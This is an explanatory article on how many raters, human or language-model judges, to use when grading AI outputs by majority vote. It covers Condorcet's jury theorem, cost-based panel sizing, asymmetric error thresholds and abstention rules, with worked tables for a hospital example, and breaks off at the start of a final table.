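# How many raters to use when grading model outputs by majority vote

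## What a panel of raters decides, and why more votes should help

Developers and users of AI models often have several raters judge the same output and take the majority answer as the verdict. For example, a hospital might want to know whether a language model's one-paragraph summary of a patient leaflet gets the dosage right, so it asks three raters to compare the summary with the leaflet. The summary is the item, and the three raters are the panel. If two vote "pass" and one votes "fail", the panel's verdict is "pass". The hospital could use one rater or nine, but more raters cost more, so it helps to know how much each extra vote adds.

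The raters may be people, such as three pharmacists, or AI models. *RoPoLL* (2026), a paper on panels whose members can fail, defines a "jury" as a set of language models that apply the same rubric (the written grading instructions) but run on different underlying models. Verga and colleagues argued in 2024 for panels of smaller, varied models in place of a single expensive one, according to *JuryProbe* (2026), a study of the errors such panels share. One model can also fill a whole panel. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an operator can ask one model the same question five times and count each answer as a separate rater's vote.

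A verdict is wrong when it disagrees with the gold label, which is the reference answer. Here, the gold label might be the finding of a senior pharmacist who checked every figure in the paragraph. In a false pass, the panel accepts a paragraph that gives a wrong dose; in a false fail, it rejects a sound one. The false pass is usually more harmful, because it puts a wrong dose in front of patients, while a false fail leads to an unnecessary rewrite. *JuryProbe* concentrates on false passes in which several model judges all accept the same corrupted factual claim. When raters instead choose the better of two outputs, a wrong verdict means choosing the worse one.

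The right answer also has to exist apart from the vote. *Jury Theorems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats this as the subject's central philosophical commitment. Correctness may not depend on who votes, how they deliberate or how the votes are counted. Whether a dosage is correct clearly meets this condition, but whether a poem is moving might not, in which case a panel grading poems measures its members' taste. A similar problem arises in practice if the gold labels came from an earlier vote among other people, because a rater's "accuracy" is then agreement with those people, including their mistakes.

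### Condorcet's jury theorem

The standard argument for using more raters comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published it in 1785. It was largely forgotten until Duncan Black rediscovered it in the 1950s. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) gives the modern form. It assumes that there are two possible answers, one of them right, and that every rater has the same accuracy p, the probability that a vote is correct, with p above one half. It also assumes that votes are independent, so knowing that one rater erred on an item doesn't help predict whether another did. Under these assumptions, a larger panel (counting odd sizes only) is always more likely to reach the right verdict, and the probability approaches 1 as the panel grows.

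The votes behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the correct answer. With many votes, the share that are correct settles near p, the probability that a single vote is correct. If p is above one half, that share ends up above one half too, so the majority is correct.

For a panel of a given size, the exact figure comes from the binomial distribution. Write q for 1 − p, the chance that a vote is wrong, and let n be odd. The probability P(n) that the majority is right is

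P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · q^(n−k), summed over k from (n+1)/2 to n,

where k is the number of correct votes and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k raters out of n. Take three raters with p = 0.8. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. Together that makes 0.896: a single rater errs on one item in five, the panel on about one in ten.

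| Raters | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.352 | 0.648 | 0.896 | 0.972 |
| 5 | 0.317 | 0.683 | 0.942 | 0.991 |
| 7 | 0.290 | 0.710 | 0.967 | 0.997 |
| 9 | 0.267 | 0.733 | 0.980 | 0.999 |

At p = 0.8, the majority vote of a panel of 13 is right with probability above 0.99. Adding raters helps more slowly when each one is less accurate, and a panel of nine at p = 0.6 is still less reliable than a single rater at p = 0.8.

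The same arithmetic predicts frequent disagreement. Three independent raters at p = 0.8 split two to one on 48% of items. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate a more extreme case, in which 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time. The majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers give each answer on about 61% of questions. A split vote alone therefore doesn't show that a panel works badly.

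When raters differ in accuracy, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best rater alone. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, consider five independent voters, two of them right 90% of the time and three right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, so relying on either of the two better voters alone would be more accurate.

Grofman and colleagues also assume, though people tend to skip this premise, that the two answers are equally likely before the vote. If 95% of a model's paragraphs are sound instead, a rater who passes everything is right 95% of the time. That is more accurate than a majority vote of three raters with p = 0.8, even though every bad paragraph gets through. A panel's accuracy therefore means little unless you know how common bad outputs are.

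### What two more votes change

Suppose n raters have chosen between two answers, where n is odd, and two more raters join. The margin, the leading answer's votes minus the other's, is odd. If it was three or more, the leader stays ahead even if both new raters vote against it. The verdict changes only if the margin was one and both new raters vote against the leader.

That can happen for better or for worse. Write m for (n+1)/2, the number of votes a majority needs. The newcomers rescue the verdict if the panel had m − 1 correct votes, one short, and both of them vote correctly. This has probability C(n, m−1) · p^(m−1) · q^m · p². They spoil it if the panel had exactly m correct votes and both of them err, which has probability C(n, m) · p^m · q^(m−1) · q². The two binomial coefficients are equal, because m − 1 and m add up to n. So the rescues come to C(n, m) · (pq)^m · p and the spoilings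 to C(n, m) · (pq)^m · q. Since p − q = 2p − 1, the difference is

P(n+2) − P(n) = (2p − 1) · C(n, (n+1)/2) · (pq)^((n+1)/2).

Grofman and colleagues write a panel's accuracy as p plus a sum of terms of this kind, one for each pair of raters added to the first rater.

When p = 0.8, going from three raters to five corrects 6.1% of verdicts and makes 1.5% wrong, a net gain of 4.6 percentage points. The two extra votes leave the verdict unchanged on more than 92% of items. More votes help because they change only close verdicts and correct more of them than they make wrong, always in the ratio p to q, which is four to one here.

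Close calls also become rarer as the panel grows, and the gains shrink with them. At p = 0.8, going from one rater to three, then to five, seven and nine, adds 9.6, 4.6, 2.5 and 1.4 points. Each gain is less than 4pq times the one before it, and 4pq is 0.64 at p = 0.8. At p = 0.6, 4pq is 0.96, and the gains start lower, at 4.8 points, but fade more slowly, to 3.5, 2.8 and 2.3. After the first few votes, an extra pair adds more to a panel of mediocre raters than to a panel of good ones, because the good panel has few errors left to correct.

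### Accuracy below one half

If p is below one half, 2p − 1 is negative and each added pair of votes makes the verdict less likely to be right, so the best odd-sized panel is a single rater. Each entry in the table's column for p = 0.4 is one minus the matching entry for p = 0.6. Nine raters who are each right 40% of the time reach the right verdict on only 27% of items.

The votes alone don't show whether the majority is right. Sasahara and colleagues point out that the pattern of splits is the same for accuracy p as for accuracy 1 − p, so seven votes against two look alike whichever side is right. This matters most for repeated runs of one model. If an operator keeps the prompt and settings fixed and draws each answer separately, the votes on a given item are independent, and the binomial formula is exact for that item. But p is the model's accuracy on that particular item, so if the model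 gets a question wrong six times in ten, more runs make a wrong majority more likely, however good the model is on average.

A high average accuracy can also hide poor performance on bad outputs. Suppose that 80% of paragraphs are sound, and that raters pass 90% of the sound ones but fail only 40% of the faulty ones. Each rater is then right on 80% of items, as before. Assume also that the raters' votes are independent given whether the paragraph is sound. One rater passes 60% of the faulty paragraphs, a panel of three passes 65%, and a panel of nine passes 73%. Overall accuracy does improve, but nine raters reach only 0.853, whereas the formula with p = 0.8 gives 0.980. This problem motivates the stricter premise that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as conditional competence. In a trial, it requires each judge to be more likely right than wrong both when the defendant is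 guilty and when the defendant is innocent.

Where raters meet that standard, a larger panel reduces both kinds of error at once. Grofman and colleagues, crediting Gelfand and Solomon, report that a jury of 12 deciding by simple majority convicts fewer innocent people and frees fewer guilty ones than a jury of 6. When the evidence is fixed, moving a statistical test's threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Adding competent raters avoids this trade-off because their votes add evidence.

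### Ties, and more than two answers

An even panel can tie. If a fair coin breaks the tie, a panel of four is exactly as accurate as a panel of three, and in general an even panel is as accurate as the odd panel with one fewer rater, as Sasahara and colleagues note. A fourth rater can change the result only by opposing a two-to-one majority and forcing a tie. This happens to a correct majority with probability 3p²q · q and to a wrong one with probability 3pq² · p. These probabilities are equal, and the coin overturns each kind of majority half the time, so the gains and losses in accuracy cancel.

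If the operator leaves ties open, four raters at p = 0.8 give the right verdict on 81.9% of items, a wrong one on 2.7%, and none on 15.4%. Three raters give a wrong verdict on 10.4%. So the fourth vote can help considerably if someone has a use for the undecided items.

Many grading schemes offer more than two labels, such as "A is better", "B is better" and "equal". The usual rule is then plurality, where the label with the most votes wins even if it gets less than half. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, prove that Condorcet's limit also holds under plurality voting, and on a weaker condition. Each voter need only be more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. For example, a voter who chooses the right answer 40% of the time meets this condition if they choose the two wrong answers 35% and 25% of the time.

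With those figures, though, accuracy rises slowly as voters are added. Eleven voters make the right answer the sole winner with probability 0.410, hardly better than one voter alone, and 101 voters reach only 0.692. If the right answer still draws 40% but three wrong answers draw 30%, 20% and 10%, 11 voters already reach 0.512. When there are many labels, a panel's accuracy therefore depends on both how often each rater is right and whether the errors are spread out or concentrated on one wrong answer.

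Grades on a scale, such as one to five, need a different rule, because a four is closer to a five than a one is. The panel can take the median, which is the middle grade when the votes are put in order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a theorem that Morreau proved in 2021 for this case. Under the theorem, the median becomes more reliable as an odd-sized panel grows, provided that the grades are independent, the raters are alike, and their tendency to grade too high or too low is smaller than their chance of choosing the right grade. According to the entry, the last condition is hardest to meet at the ends of the scale, where almost all errors are in the same direction.

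### What the theorem leaves out

By Condorcet's theorem, adding two more votes always makes the majority more accurate as long as p is above one half, so the theorem alone gives the hospital no reason to stop adding raters. Going from seven raters to nine adds 1.4 percentage points of accuracy at p = 0.8. Whether that gain is worth paying for depends on how much a vote costs and how bad a wrong verdict would be.

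Under the theorem, the panel must also reach a verdict on every item, and a five-to-four vote counts the same as a nine-to-nothing vote. The hospital could instead pass the close ones to a senior pharmacist.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Raters who never talk to each other can still make the same mistake if they all read the same misleading sentence. Because such common causes are everywhere, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects as untenable the idea that huge groups become infallible. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared the majority verdicts of language model judges with a simulation in which the same judges erred independently. The real panels fell short of the simulated ones by 8 to 22 percentage points.

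## The best panel size when each vote has a price

Under Condorcet's assumptions another pair of raters always helps, so the reason to stop has to come from cost. Libby and Glass (2010), in *The Calculus of Committee Composition*, put a price on each judge and a price on each wrong decision, and look for the panel that costs least overall. If n raters grade an item, the expected total cost T(n) is

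T(n) = c · n + L · (1 − P(n)),

where c is the cost of one vote, L is the cost of a wrong verdict, and P(n) is the probability that the panel's verdict is right. Earlier studies of panel size, they write, left the cost of a mistake out of the calculation. Once it is in, a percentage point of accuracy has a price that an organisation can compare with a judge's fee.

The cost of a wrong verdict, L, and the cost of a vote, c, must be in the same unit, such as money or staff time. The best panel size then depends only on their ratio, R = L/c, which is the number of votes that one wrong verdict is worth.

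### When another pair pays for itself

Going from n raters to n + 2 costs 2c and saves L times the gain in accuracy. Dividing both by c gives the stopping rule: add two more raters as long as

R · (P(n+2) − P(n)) > 2.

If raters are independent and equally accurate, each added pair improves accuracy less than the pair before it. Once a pair isn't worth its price, no later pair will be, so larger panels don't need to be checked. Even sizes can also be ruled out, because when a coin flip breaks ties, adding one vote to an odd panel raises the cost but not the accuracy.

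Suppose the hospital's raters are independent and each right 80% of the time, a wrong verdict costs 1, and a vote costs 0.005. The panel must give a verdict on every paragraph. Two more votes cost 0.01, so adding a pair of raters is worthwhile only if it raises accuracy by at least one percentage point. Going from seven raters to nine adds 1.4 points, and going from nine to eleven adds 0.8. Nine raters are therefore best, at an expected total cost of 0.0646 per paragraph.

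| Raters | Cost of votes | Expected cost of wrong verdicts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.2000 | 0.2050 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.1040 | 0.1190 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.0579 | 0.0829 |
| 7 | 0.035 | 0.0333 | 0.0683 |
| 9 | 0.045 | 0.0196 | 0.0646 |
| 11 | 0.055 | 0.0117 | 0.0667 |
| 13 | 0.065 | 0.0070 | 0.0720 |

The total cost changes little near the minimum. It is 6% higher with seven raters than with nine, and 3% higher with eleven, so the hospital would lose little by using two raters too many or too few. But with three raters, the total is almost twice as high as with nine.

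The rule also works with measured gains, which can be far smaller than the binomial formula predicts. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, tried all ten three-judge panels that its five best judges could form. The best panel was right on 89.61% of items, against 89.55% for the best single judge. The two extra votes added only 0.06 percentage points, so they would be worth buying only if a wrong verdict cost more than about 3,300 times as much as a vote. Three independent raters, each at 89.55%, would have gained 7.4 points over one, making the extra votes worth buying if a wrong verdict cost more than 27 times as much as a vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* likewise puts the value of additional judges near zero. Panel sizes calculated from the binomial formula are reliable only to the extent that raters err independently.

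### Why better raters can justify a larger panel

Libby and Glass show that an organisation with more accurate raters sometimes needs more of them, which they call a paradox. In their example, a wrong decision costs 55 times as much as a rater, so adding two raters is worthwhile only if it raises the panel's accuracy by at least 2/55, or 0.0364. If each rater is correct with probability p = 0.70, going from five raters to seven adds 0.0370 and going from seven to nine adds only 0.0272, so seven is best. If p = 0.65, going from five to seven adds only 0.0353, so five is best.

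Panels of five and seven cost almost the same. At p = 0.70, a panel of seven costs the equivalent of 13.93 votes per item and a panel of five costs 13.97. At p = 0.65, seven costs 17.99 and five costs 17.93. Choosing the wrong size would waste less than a tenth of a vote per item, whereas using raters with p = 0.70 instead of 0.65 saves about four. More accurate raters are therefore still well worth having, and the paradox concerns only how many to hire.

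A new pair of better raters is less likely to change the verdict, but a change is more likely to be a correction. When a panel grows from five to seven, the new pair changes 11.8% of verdicts at p = 0.65 and only 9.3% at p = 0.70, because better raters produce fewer close votes. But the excess of corrections over mistakes rises from 30% of the changes to 40%, so adding the pair improves accuracy slightly more at p = 0.70.

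Setting the derivative of the gain to zero shows where it peaks:

p = 1/2 + 1/(2√(n+2)).

Going from one rater to three helps most when each is right about 79% of the time. Going from three to five helps most at 72%, and going from five to seven at 69%. *Voting for Image Scoring and Assessment (VISA)*, which applies Condorcet's theorem to reading medical images in clinical trials, also finds that a jury gains most over a single reader when each reader is right between 70% and 80% of the time.

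When each rater's accuracy p is close to 0.5 or 1, the best panel is a single rater. Going from one rater to three raises the majority's accuracy by (2p − 1)p(1 − p), which falls to zero at both p = 0.5 and p = 1. Near 0.5, added raters overturn correct verdicts almost as often as they fix wrong ones. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) gives the slope of the majority's accuracy at p = 0.5 as roughly √(2n/π) for large panels of n raters. By that approximation, 101 raters who are each right 51% of the time reach a majority accuracy of only about 58%. Near p = 1, extra raters have hardly any mistakes to correct.

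| Accuracy of each rater | Best size, R = 55 | Best size, R = 100 | Best size, R = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 11 | 23 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 11 | 15 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Going from one rater to three raises the chance of a correct verdict by at most 0.096, whatever the raters' accuracy, so one rater is always enough if a wrong verdict costs less than about 21 votes. The paradox that better raters can need a larger panel occurs only at some ratios of the cost of a wrong verdict to the cost of a vote. Libby and Glass compared raters who are 65% and 70% accurate and found three ranges of this ratio in which the better raters need the larger panel. Under the stopping rule, these ranges are about 24 to 29, 38 to 43 and 54 to 57. Above 60, the better raters never need the larger panel.

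The paradox also occurs when a panel adds up scores instead of counting votes. In one of their simulations, judges who were 70% accurate scored the options on very different scales, and the panel chose the option with the higher total. This method was less accurate than a majority vote among the same judges, yet its best panel size was five, compared with seven for the majority vote.

All of these panel sizes are calculated with each rater's accuracy held fixed. Arrhenius and Markström point out that earlier models, including those that weigh salaries against mistakes, do the same, so those models leave out the option of spending the money to make each rater more accurate.

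### What existing panels imply about costs

Knowing any two of rater accuracy, panel size and cost ratio gives a range for the third. A team that always uses three independent raters at p = 0.8 is acting as though a wrong verdict costs 21 to 43 times as much as a vote. It should use one rater if the ratio is below 21 and five if it is above 43.

Libby and Glass apply this reasoning to figure skating, where nine judges score each performance. They estimated a judge's accuracy at 76% by counting how often judges at the 2006 US Junior Figure Skating Championship failed to give the highest score to a stage's top competitor. At that accuracy, nine judges is the best number only if a wrong result costs between 100 and 152 times as much as a judge.

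That range depends heavily on the estimate of the judges' accuracy. The authors call 76% an upper limit, because it assumes that the top competitor really was the best. If the judges were 70% accurate, the same nine-judge panel would imply a ratio between about 73 and 97, which doesn't overlap with the authors' range. The voting method is also a problem. The majority formula gives almost exactly their range, but skating adds up the judges' scores, and in their own simulation adding scores like these was more accurate than a majority vote.

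For boxing, the calculation was used to find the range of judges' fees at which a panel of three is best. Three judges score a World Boxing Association bout, and in 2006 a judge agreed with the majority 95% of the time. The calculation uses this rate as each judge's accuracy and sets the cost of a wrong decision at $100,000, the prize that would go to the wrong boxer. At p = 0.95, going from one judge to three adds 0.04275 to accuracy, worth $4,275, or about $2,138 per added judge. Going from three to five is worth only $305 per added judge. Three judges are therefore best if the fee is between $305 and $2,138. The International Boxing Organization paid a fee of $1,200 for a bout with that prize, which is within the range, but this is weak support for the calculation because the upper limit is seven times the lower one.

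For a prize of $1 million, judges received $2,000, and the same calculation gives an optimal panel of five. Libby and Glass suggest that the procedure isn't optimal. It could equally be that a wrong decision costs the organisers less than the prize, since they pay the prize whichever boxer wins.

Agreement with the majority is also an odd measure of accuracy. If three independent judges are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q, each is outvoted with probability pq, so even judges who tossed coins would agree with the majority 75% of the time. At 95% agreement the distortion is small, because independent judges would have an accuracy of just under 95%. Shared mistakes are a more serious problem, because if all three judges misjudge a bout in the same way, the method counts all three votes as correct.

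Their third case, grant review, infers the reviewers' accuracy from the panel size. They assume that ten reviewers, each costing $20 per grant, are the best number for a $400,000 grant. If a wrong award wastes the full grant, the reviewers must be right 87–89% of the time before discussing it. If it wastes only 1% of the grant, they must be right 67–69% of the time. A hundredfold change in the estimated cost of a mistake shifts the implied accuracy by about 20 points. The method is more useful for checking whether an organisation's assumptions are consistent than for measuring any one of them.

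### Adding weaker raters

Organisations usually consult their most accurate judges first, as Libby and Glass note, so the next rater may well be less accurate than those already on the panel. Libby and Glass start with three raters who are each right 80% of the time and whose majority is right 89.6% of the time. Adding raters who are right 60% of the time makes the panel less accurate at first, even though each is better than chance. The panel doesn't regain its original accuracy until 22 of them have joined, for a total of 25.

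This happens because two new raters can change the verdict only when the original three split two to one. On 38.4% of items, exactly two of the original raters are right, and the verdict becomes wrong if both new raters are wrong. On 9.6% of items, exactly one is right, and the verdict becomes right if both new raters are right. The first case is four times as common as the second, so the new pair improves the panel only if both are right more than four times as often as both are wrong. Two raters at 60% accuracy are both right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time, a ratio of only 2.25, so the panel's accuracy falls to 86.9%. Two raters at 70% are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so the panel's accuracy rises to 90.8%. The break-even accuracy for a pair joining three raters at 80% is two thirds.

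When the added raters are 60% accurate, the panel's accuracy falls to a low of 86.0% after six have joined, then climbs slowly. The stopping rule can fail here, because a pair that doesn't pay for itself may come before many pairs that do. Finding the best size therefore requires calculating the total cost of every available size. At the hospital's prices, 22 extra votes wouldn't pay for themselves even if the larger panel never made a mistake, because they cost 0.11 per paragraph and wrong verdicts by the original three raters cost only 0.104.

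The damage comes from giving every rater an equal vote. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) derives the best weights for raters who err independently, and any rater better than random guessing gets a positive weight.

### When a false pass costs more than a false fail

So far we have treated all wrong verdicts as equally harmful, although a false pass usually does the hospital more harm than a false fail. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that a simple majority makes the fewest errors when the two answers are equally likely beforehand. But if one kind of error is more harmful, the rule that makes the fewest errors may not do the least harm.

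For a given set of votes, the expected loss from passing the paragraph is the loss from a false pass times the probability that the paragraph is faulty. The expected loss from failing it is the loss from a false fail times the probability that it is sound. The panel should therefore pass the paragraph only if the odds that it is sound exceed the loss from a false pass divided by the loss from a false fail. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) proves this rule for a system that labels scientific claims as supported or refuted.

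Suppose each rater is right with probability p on sound and faulty paragraphs alike. Then every pass vote multiplies the odds that the paragraph is sound by p/q, and every fail vote divides them by the same amount. If d is the number of pass votes minus the number of fail votes, the panel should pass the paragraph when

(p/q)^d > κ, where κ = (share faulty × cost of a false pass) / (share sound × cost of a false fail).

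The symbol κ comes from *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026), which gives the corresponding rule for raters whose accuracy differs between good and bad items. When κ is 1, any lead for "pass" is enough, which is majority rule.

Suppose that half the paragraphs are faulty, a false pass costs 1.8 and a false fail costs 0.2, so the average cost is still 1. Then κ is 9. With p = 0.8, each vote changes the odds by a factor of four, so a pass needs a lead of at least two votes. An odd panel can't have a lead of two, so it needs a lead of three.

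| Raters | Pass votes needed | False passes, % of faulty items | False fails, % of sound items | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0646 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.3 | 8.6 | 0.0563 |
| 8 | 5 | 1.0 | 5.6 | 0.0550 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.5 | 14.8 | 0.0540 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.7 | 26.3 | 0.0573 |

Raising the threshold from five pass votes to six cuts the cost of the nine-rater panel by about 13%. If the threshold can exceed a bare majority, the best panel has seven raters and requires five pass votes. That panel sends back about one in seven sound paragraphs, so the hospital should check that a rewrite is as cheap as it assumed. A panel of eight costs only slightly more and sends back far fewer sound paragraphs, so even-sized panels, which were pointless under majority rule, become reasonable choices.

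The required lead depends on κ and p but not on the size of the panel. If the required lead is three, seven raters must split at least five to two (71%), while 99 raters need only 51 to 48 (52%). A fixed requirement such as "two thirds must approve" therefore becomes stricter as a panel grows. Small differences in cost may not change the threshold. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) calculates how unequal the shares of the two answers can be before a simple majority stops being the best rule. For odd panels with equal error rates, the limits are q/p and p/q, and the same limits apply to κ. At p = 0.8, majority rule is best when κ is between a quarter and four.

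When good and bad outputs aren't equally common, the best threshold can change even if both mistakes cost the same. If 95% of paragraphs are sound and either mistake costs 1, passing everything ungraded costs 0.05 per paragraph, while a nine-rater majority vote costs 0.0646. The best panel has five raters and passes any paragraph that gets at least two pass votes. It costs 0.0445 per paragraph, only 0.0055 less than not grading at all.

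At the extremes, a panel can require approval from every rater or from only one. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used pairs of classifiers to identify which speakers at city council meetings were members of the public. The pair with the highest precision labelled a speaker as public only if both classifiers did, and 93.0% of the speakers it labelled as public were. The pair with the highest recall required only one classifier to label a speaker as public, and it found 85.4% of the public speakers. A majority vote gave the best balance between precision and recall.

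Such rules get harsher or laxer with every added rater. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tests a "pessimistic" rule that rejects a solution if any of 16 model judgments is negative. With 16 independent raters at p = 0.8, that rule would reject 97% of correct solutions. The paper also sets limits of 0%, 5% and 10% on the share of correct solutions that a rule may reject. Setting such a limit is a practical alternative when nobody can put a price on a false fail.

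Li and Hai tested the choice of threshold on 174,384 votes by 28 language models, which checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and the truthfulness of answers. They defined loss as the percentage of good items rejected plus κ times the percentage of bad items accepted. Using half the items, they estimated each model's approval rates and chose the threshold that would minimise loss if votes were independent, then tested it on the other half. Across values of κ from a quarter to four, the average loss fell from 60.25 under majority rule to 52.50. Part of this gain may come from correcting for models that approve too readily or too rarely, since the method uses their approval rates as well as κ. Allowing for correlated errors reduced the loss only slightly further, to 50.77.

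Model raters often approve too readily. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The models typically accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. If a rater passes 96% of good items and 75% of bad ones, a pass vote raises the odds that an item is good by a factor of 1.28, while a fail vote cuts them by a factor of 6.25, so one fail vote outweighs seven pass votes.

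Jain and colleagues therefore let a minority of votes reject a piece of feedback. When four "invalid" votes out of 14 were enough, the panel caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% under a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. With the two rates above, both kinds of error weighted equally, and 7.5% of feedback invalid, as in their data, the formula for independent raters gives a similar threshold of three votes. They chose four for a different purpose, to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, and they needed human-labelled examples to find that threshold.

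## Allowing the panel to abstain

So far the hospital's panel has had to pass or fail every paragraph, including those on which it split four to three. Suppose it can now abstain and send a paragraph to the senior pharmacist. Abstaining costs 0.1, and a wrong verdict costs 1. The 0.1 should cover everything that follows from abstaining, including the pharmacist's mistakes. For example, if her time costs 0.08 and she gets 2% of the referred paragraphs wrong, abstaining costs 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.1. As before, the raters are independent, right 80% of the time, and paid 0.005 a vote. The hospital now has to choose both the size of the panel and the lead it requires before it accepts a verdict.

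### What a lead is worth

As in the earlier rule for passing a paragraph, each vote multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by p/q, because a rater is p/q times as likely to choose an answer if it is right as if it is wrong. If h raters choose one answer and k choose the other, with h larger than k, opposing votes cancel and only the difference counts:

odds that the leading answer is right = prior odds × (p/q)^(h−k).

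List (2004), in *On the significance of the absolute margin*, traces this formula to Condorcet. Once you know the margin and the raters' accuracy, neither the size of the panel nor the majority's share of the vote changes the odds that the leading answer is right. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand and p is 0.8, the leading answer is 16 times as likely to be right as wrong, whether the vote is 2 to 0 or 51 to 49.

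| Margin | Odds that the leading answer is right | Chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 256 to 1 | 0.4% |

The formula needs a known p. In *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, Romeijn and Atkinson start from a range of possible accuracies and update it using the vote. Panel size then matters again, because a close split in a large panel suggests that the raters are inaccurate. Suppose the hospital knows only that its raters are all right 60% of the time or all right 90% of the time, and considers both equally likely. After a vote of three to nothing, the leading answer has a 6.4% chance of being wrong. After a vote of six to three, which has the same margin, the chance is 20.1%, because raters who were right 90% of the time would rarely split that way.

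### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify something. If a wrong verdict carries a penalty of 1 and a correct one carries none, the expected penalty for giving a verdict is the probability e that it is wrong. Abstaining carries a fixed penalty a, so the system should abstain whenever e is greater than a.

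For independent raters and equally likely answers, e is 1 / (1 + (p/q)^d) at a margin of d, so the panel should give a verdict only when

(p/q)^d ≥ (1 − a)/a.

With the hospital's penalties, the right-hand side is 9. A margin of one gives odds of four to one, a 20% chance of error, so the panel should abstain. A margin of two gives 16 to one, a 5.9% chance of error, so it should decide. If the penalty for abstaining were 0.2 or more, a margin of one would be enough, and the panel would abstain only on a tie, which requires an even number of raters. Above 0.5, it should never abstain, because a coin toss would have a lower expected penalty.

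Sometimes even a correct verdict has a cost. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) describes cost functions that assign separate costs to correct, wrong and rejected cases ("reject" is the usual word for abstention in this literature). The same comparison then gives a slightly different threshold, and abstaining is better when e exceeds (cost of abstaining − cost of a correct verdict) / (cost of a wrong verdict − cost of a correct verdict).

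Chow's rule doesn't require an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that with an abstention cost of 0.2, a system has to know whether the probability of an answer exceeds 0.8, but not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. This helps the hospital, which will only have a rough estimate of p. With an abstention cost of 0.1, giving a verdict at a margin of two is right if p is at least 0.75, and at a margin of three if p is at least about 0.675. In an odd panel, requiring a margin of three remains the best policy until p reaches 0.9, when a margin of one is enough.

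### Choosing the size and the lead together

The rule sets the lead needed for a verdict at two votes for even panels and three for odd panels, which can't have a margin of two. The total cost is the cost of the votes, plus the probability of a wrong verdict, plus 0.1 times the probability of abstaining. Coverage is the share of items on which the panel gives a verdict.

| Raters | Lead required | Coverage | Wrong verdicts, % of all items | Total cost | Total cost if the panel must decide |
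|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 68.0% | 4.0 | 0.0820 | 0.2100 |
| 3 | 3 | 52.0% | 0.8 | 0.0710 | 0.1190 |
| 4 | 2 | 84.6% | 2.7 | 0.0626 | 0.1240 |
| 5 | 3 | 74.4% | 0.7 | 0.0573 | 0.0829 |
| 6 | 2 | 91.8% | 1.7 | 0.0552 | 0.0879 |
| 7 | 3 | 85.7% | 0.5 | 0.0540 | 0.0683 |
| 8 | 2 | 95.4% | 1.0 | 0.0550 | 0.0733 |
| 9 | 3 | 91.7% | 0.3 | 0.0563 | 0.0646 |

The best panel that can abstain has seven raters and gives a verdict only when at least five agree. It costs 0.0540 per paragraph, 16% less than the best panel that must always decide, which has nine raters and costs 0.0646. Out of 1,000 paragraphs, the seven raters decide about 857, get about five of those wrong, and send the other 143 to the pharmacist. If they had to decide all 1,000, they would get about 33 wrong.

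Panels with an even number of raters are wasteful under simple majority rule, but they become useful when the panel can abstain. Four raters then need fewer votes per verdict than three. A panel of three has to abstain when it splits two to one. A fourth vote turns many of those splits into three to one, which is enough for a verdict, so coverage rises from 52.0% to 84.6%. A fifth vote can't settle a two-to-two tie, because three to two is still too close. But it can turn three to one into three to two, which removes the verdict. Coverage therefore drops to 74.4%, and wrong verdicts fall from 2.7% to 0.7%. As the panel grows, extra votes alternate between raising coverage and reducing errors.

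Both kinds of vote help, so every panel size from three to nine is the cheapest at some price per vote. For example, four raters are cheapest if a vote costs 0.012, and eight if it costs 0.0038. Above about 0.0147 per vote, it is cheapest for the hospital to send every paragraph straight to the pharmacist.

At the hospital's prices, six, seven and eight raters cost almost the same, so the hospital can choose between them on other grounds. A panel of eight sends the pharmacist only a third as many paragraphs as a panel of seven. But it gives verdicts at a margin of two, which is a mistake if the raters turn out to be right only 70% of the time, because the chance of error at that margin would then be 15.5%.

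A lead can also be too strict. For seven raters at p = 0.8, the options are:

| Lead required | Coverage | Wrong verdicts, % of all items | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.33 | 0.0683 |
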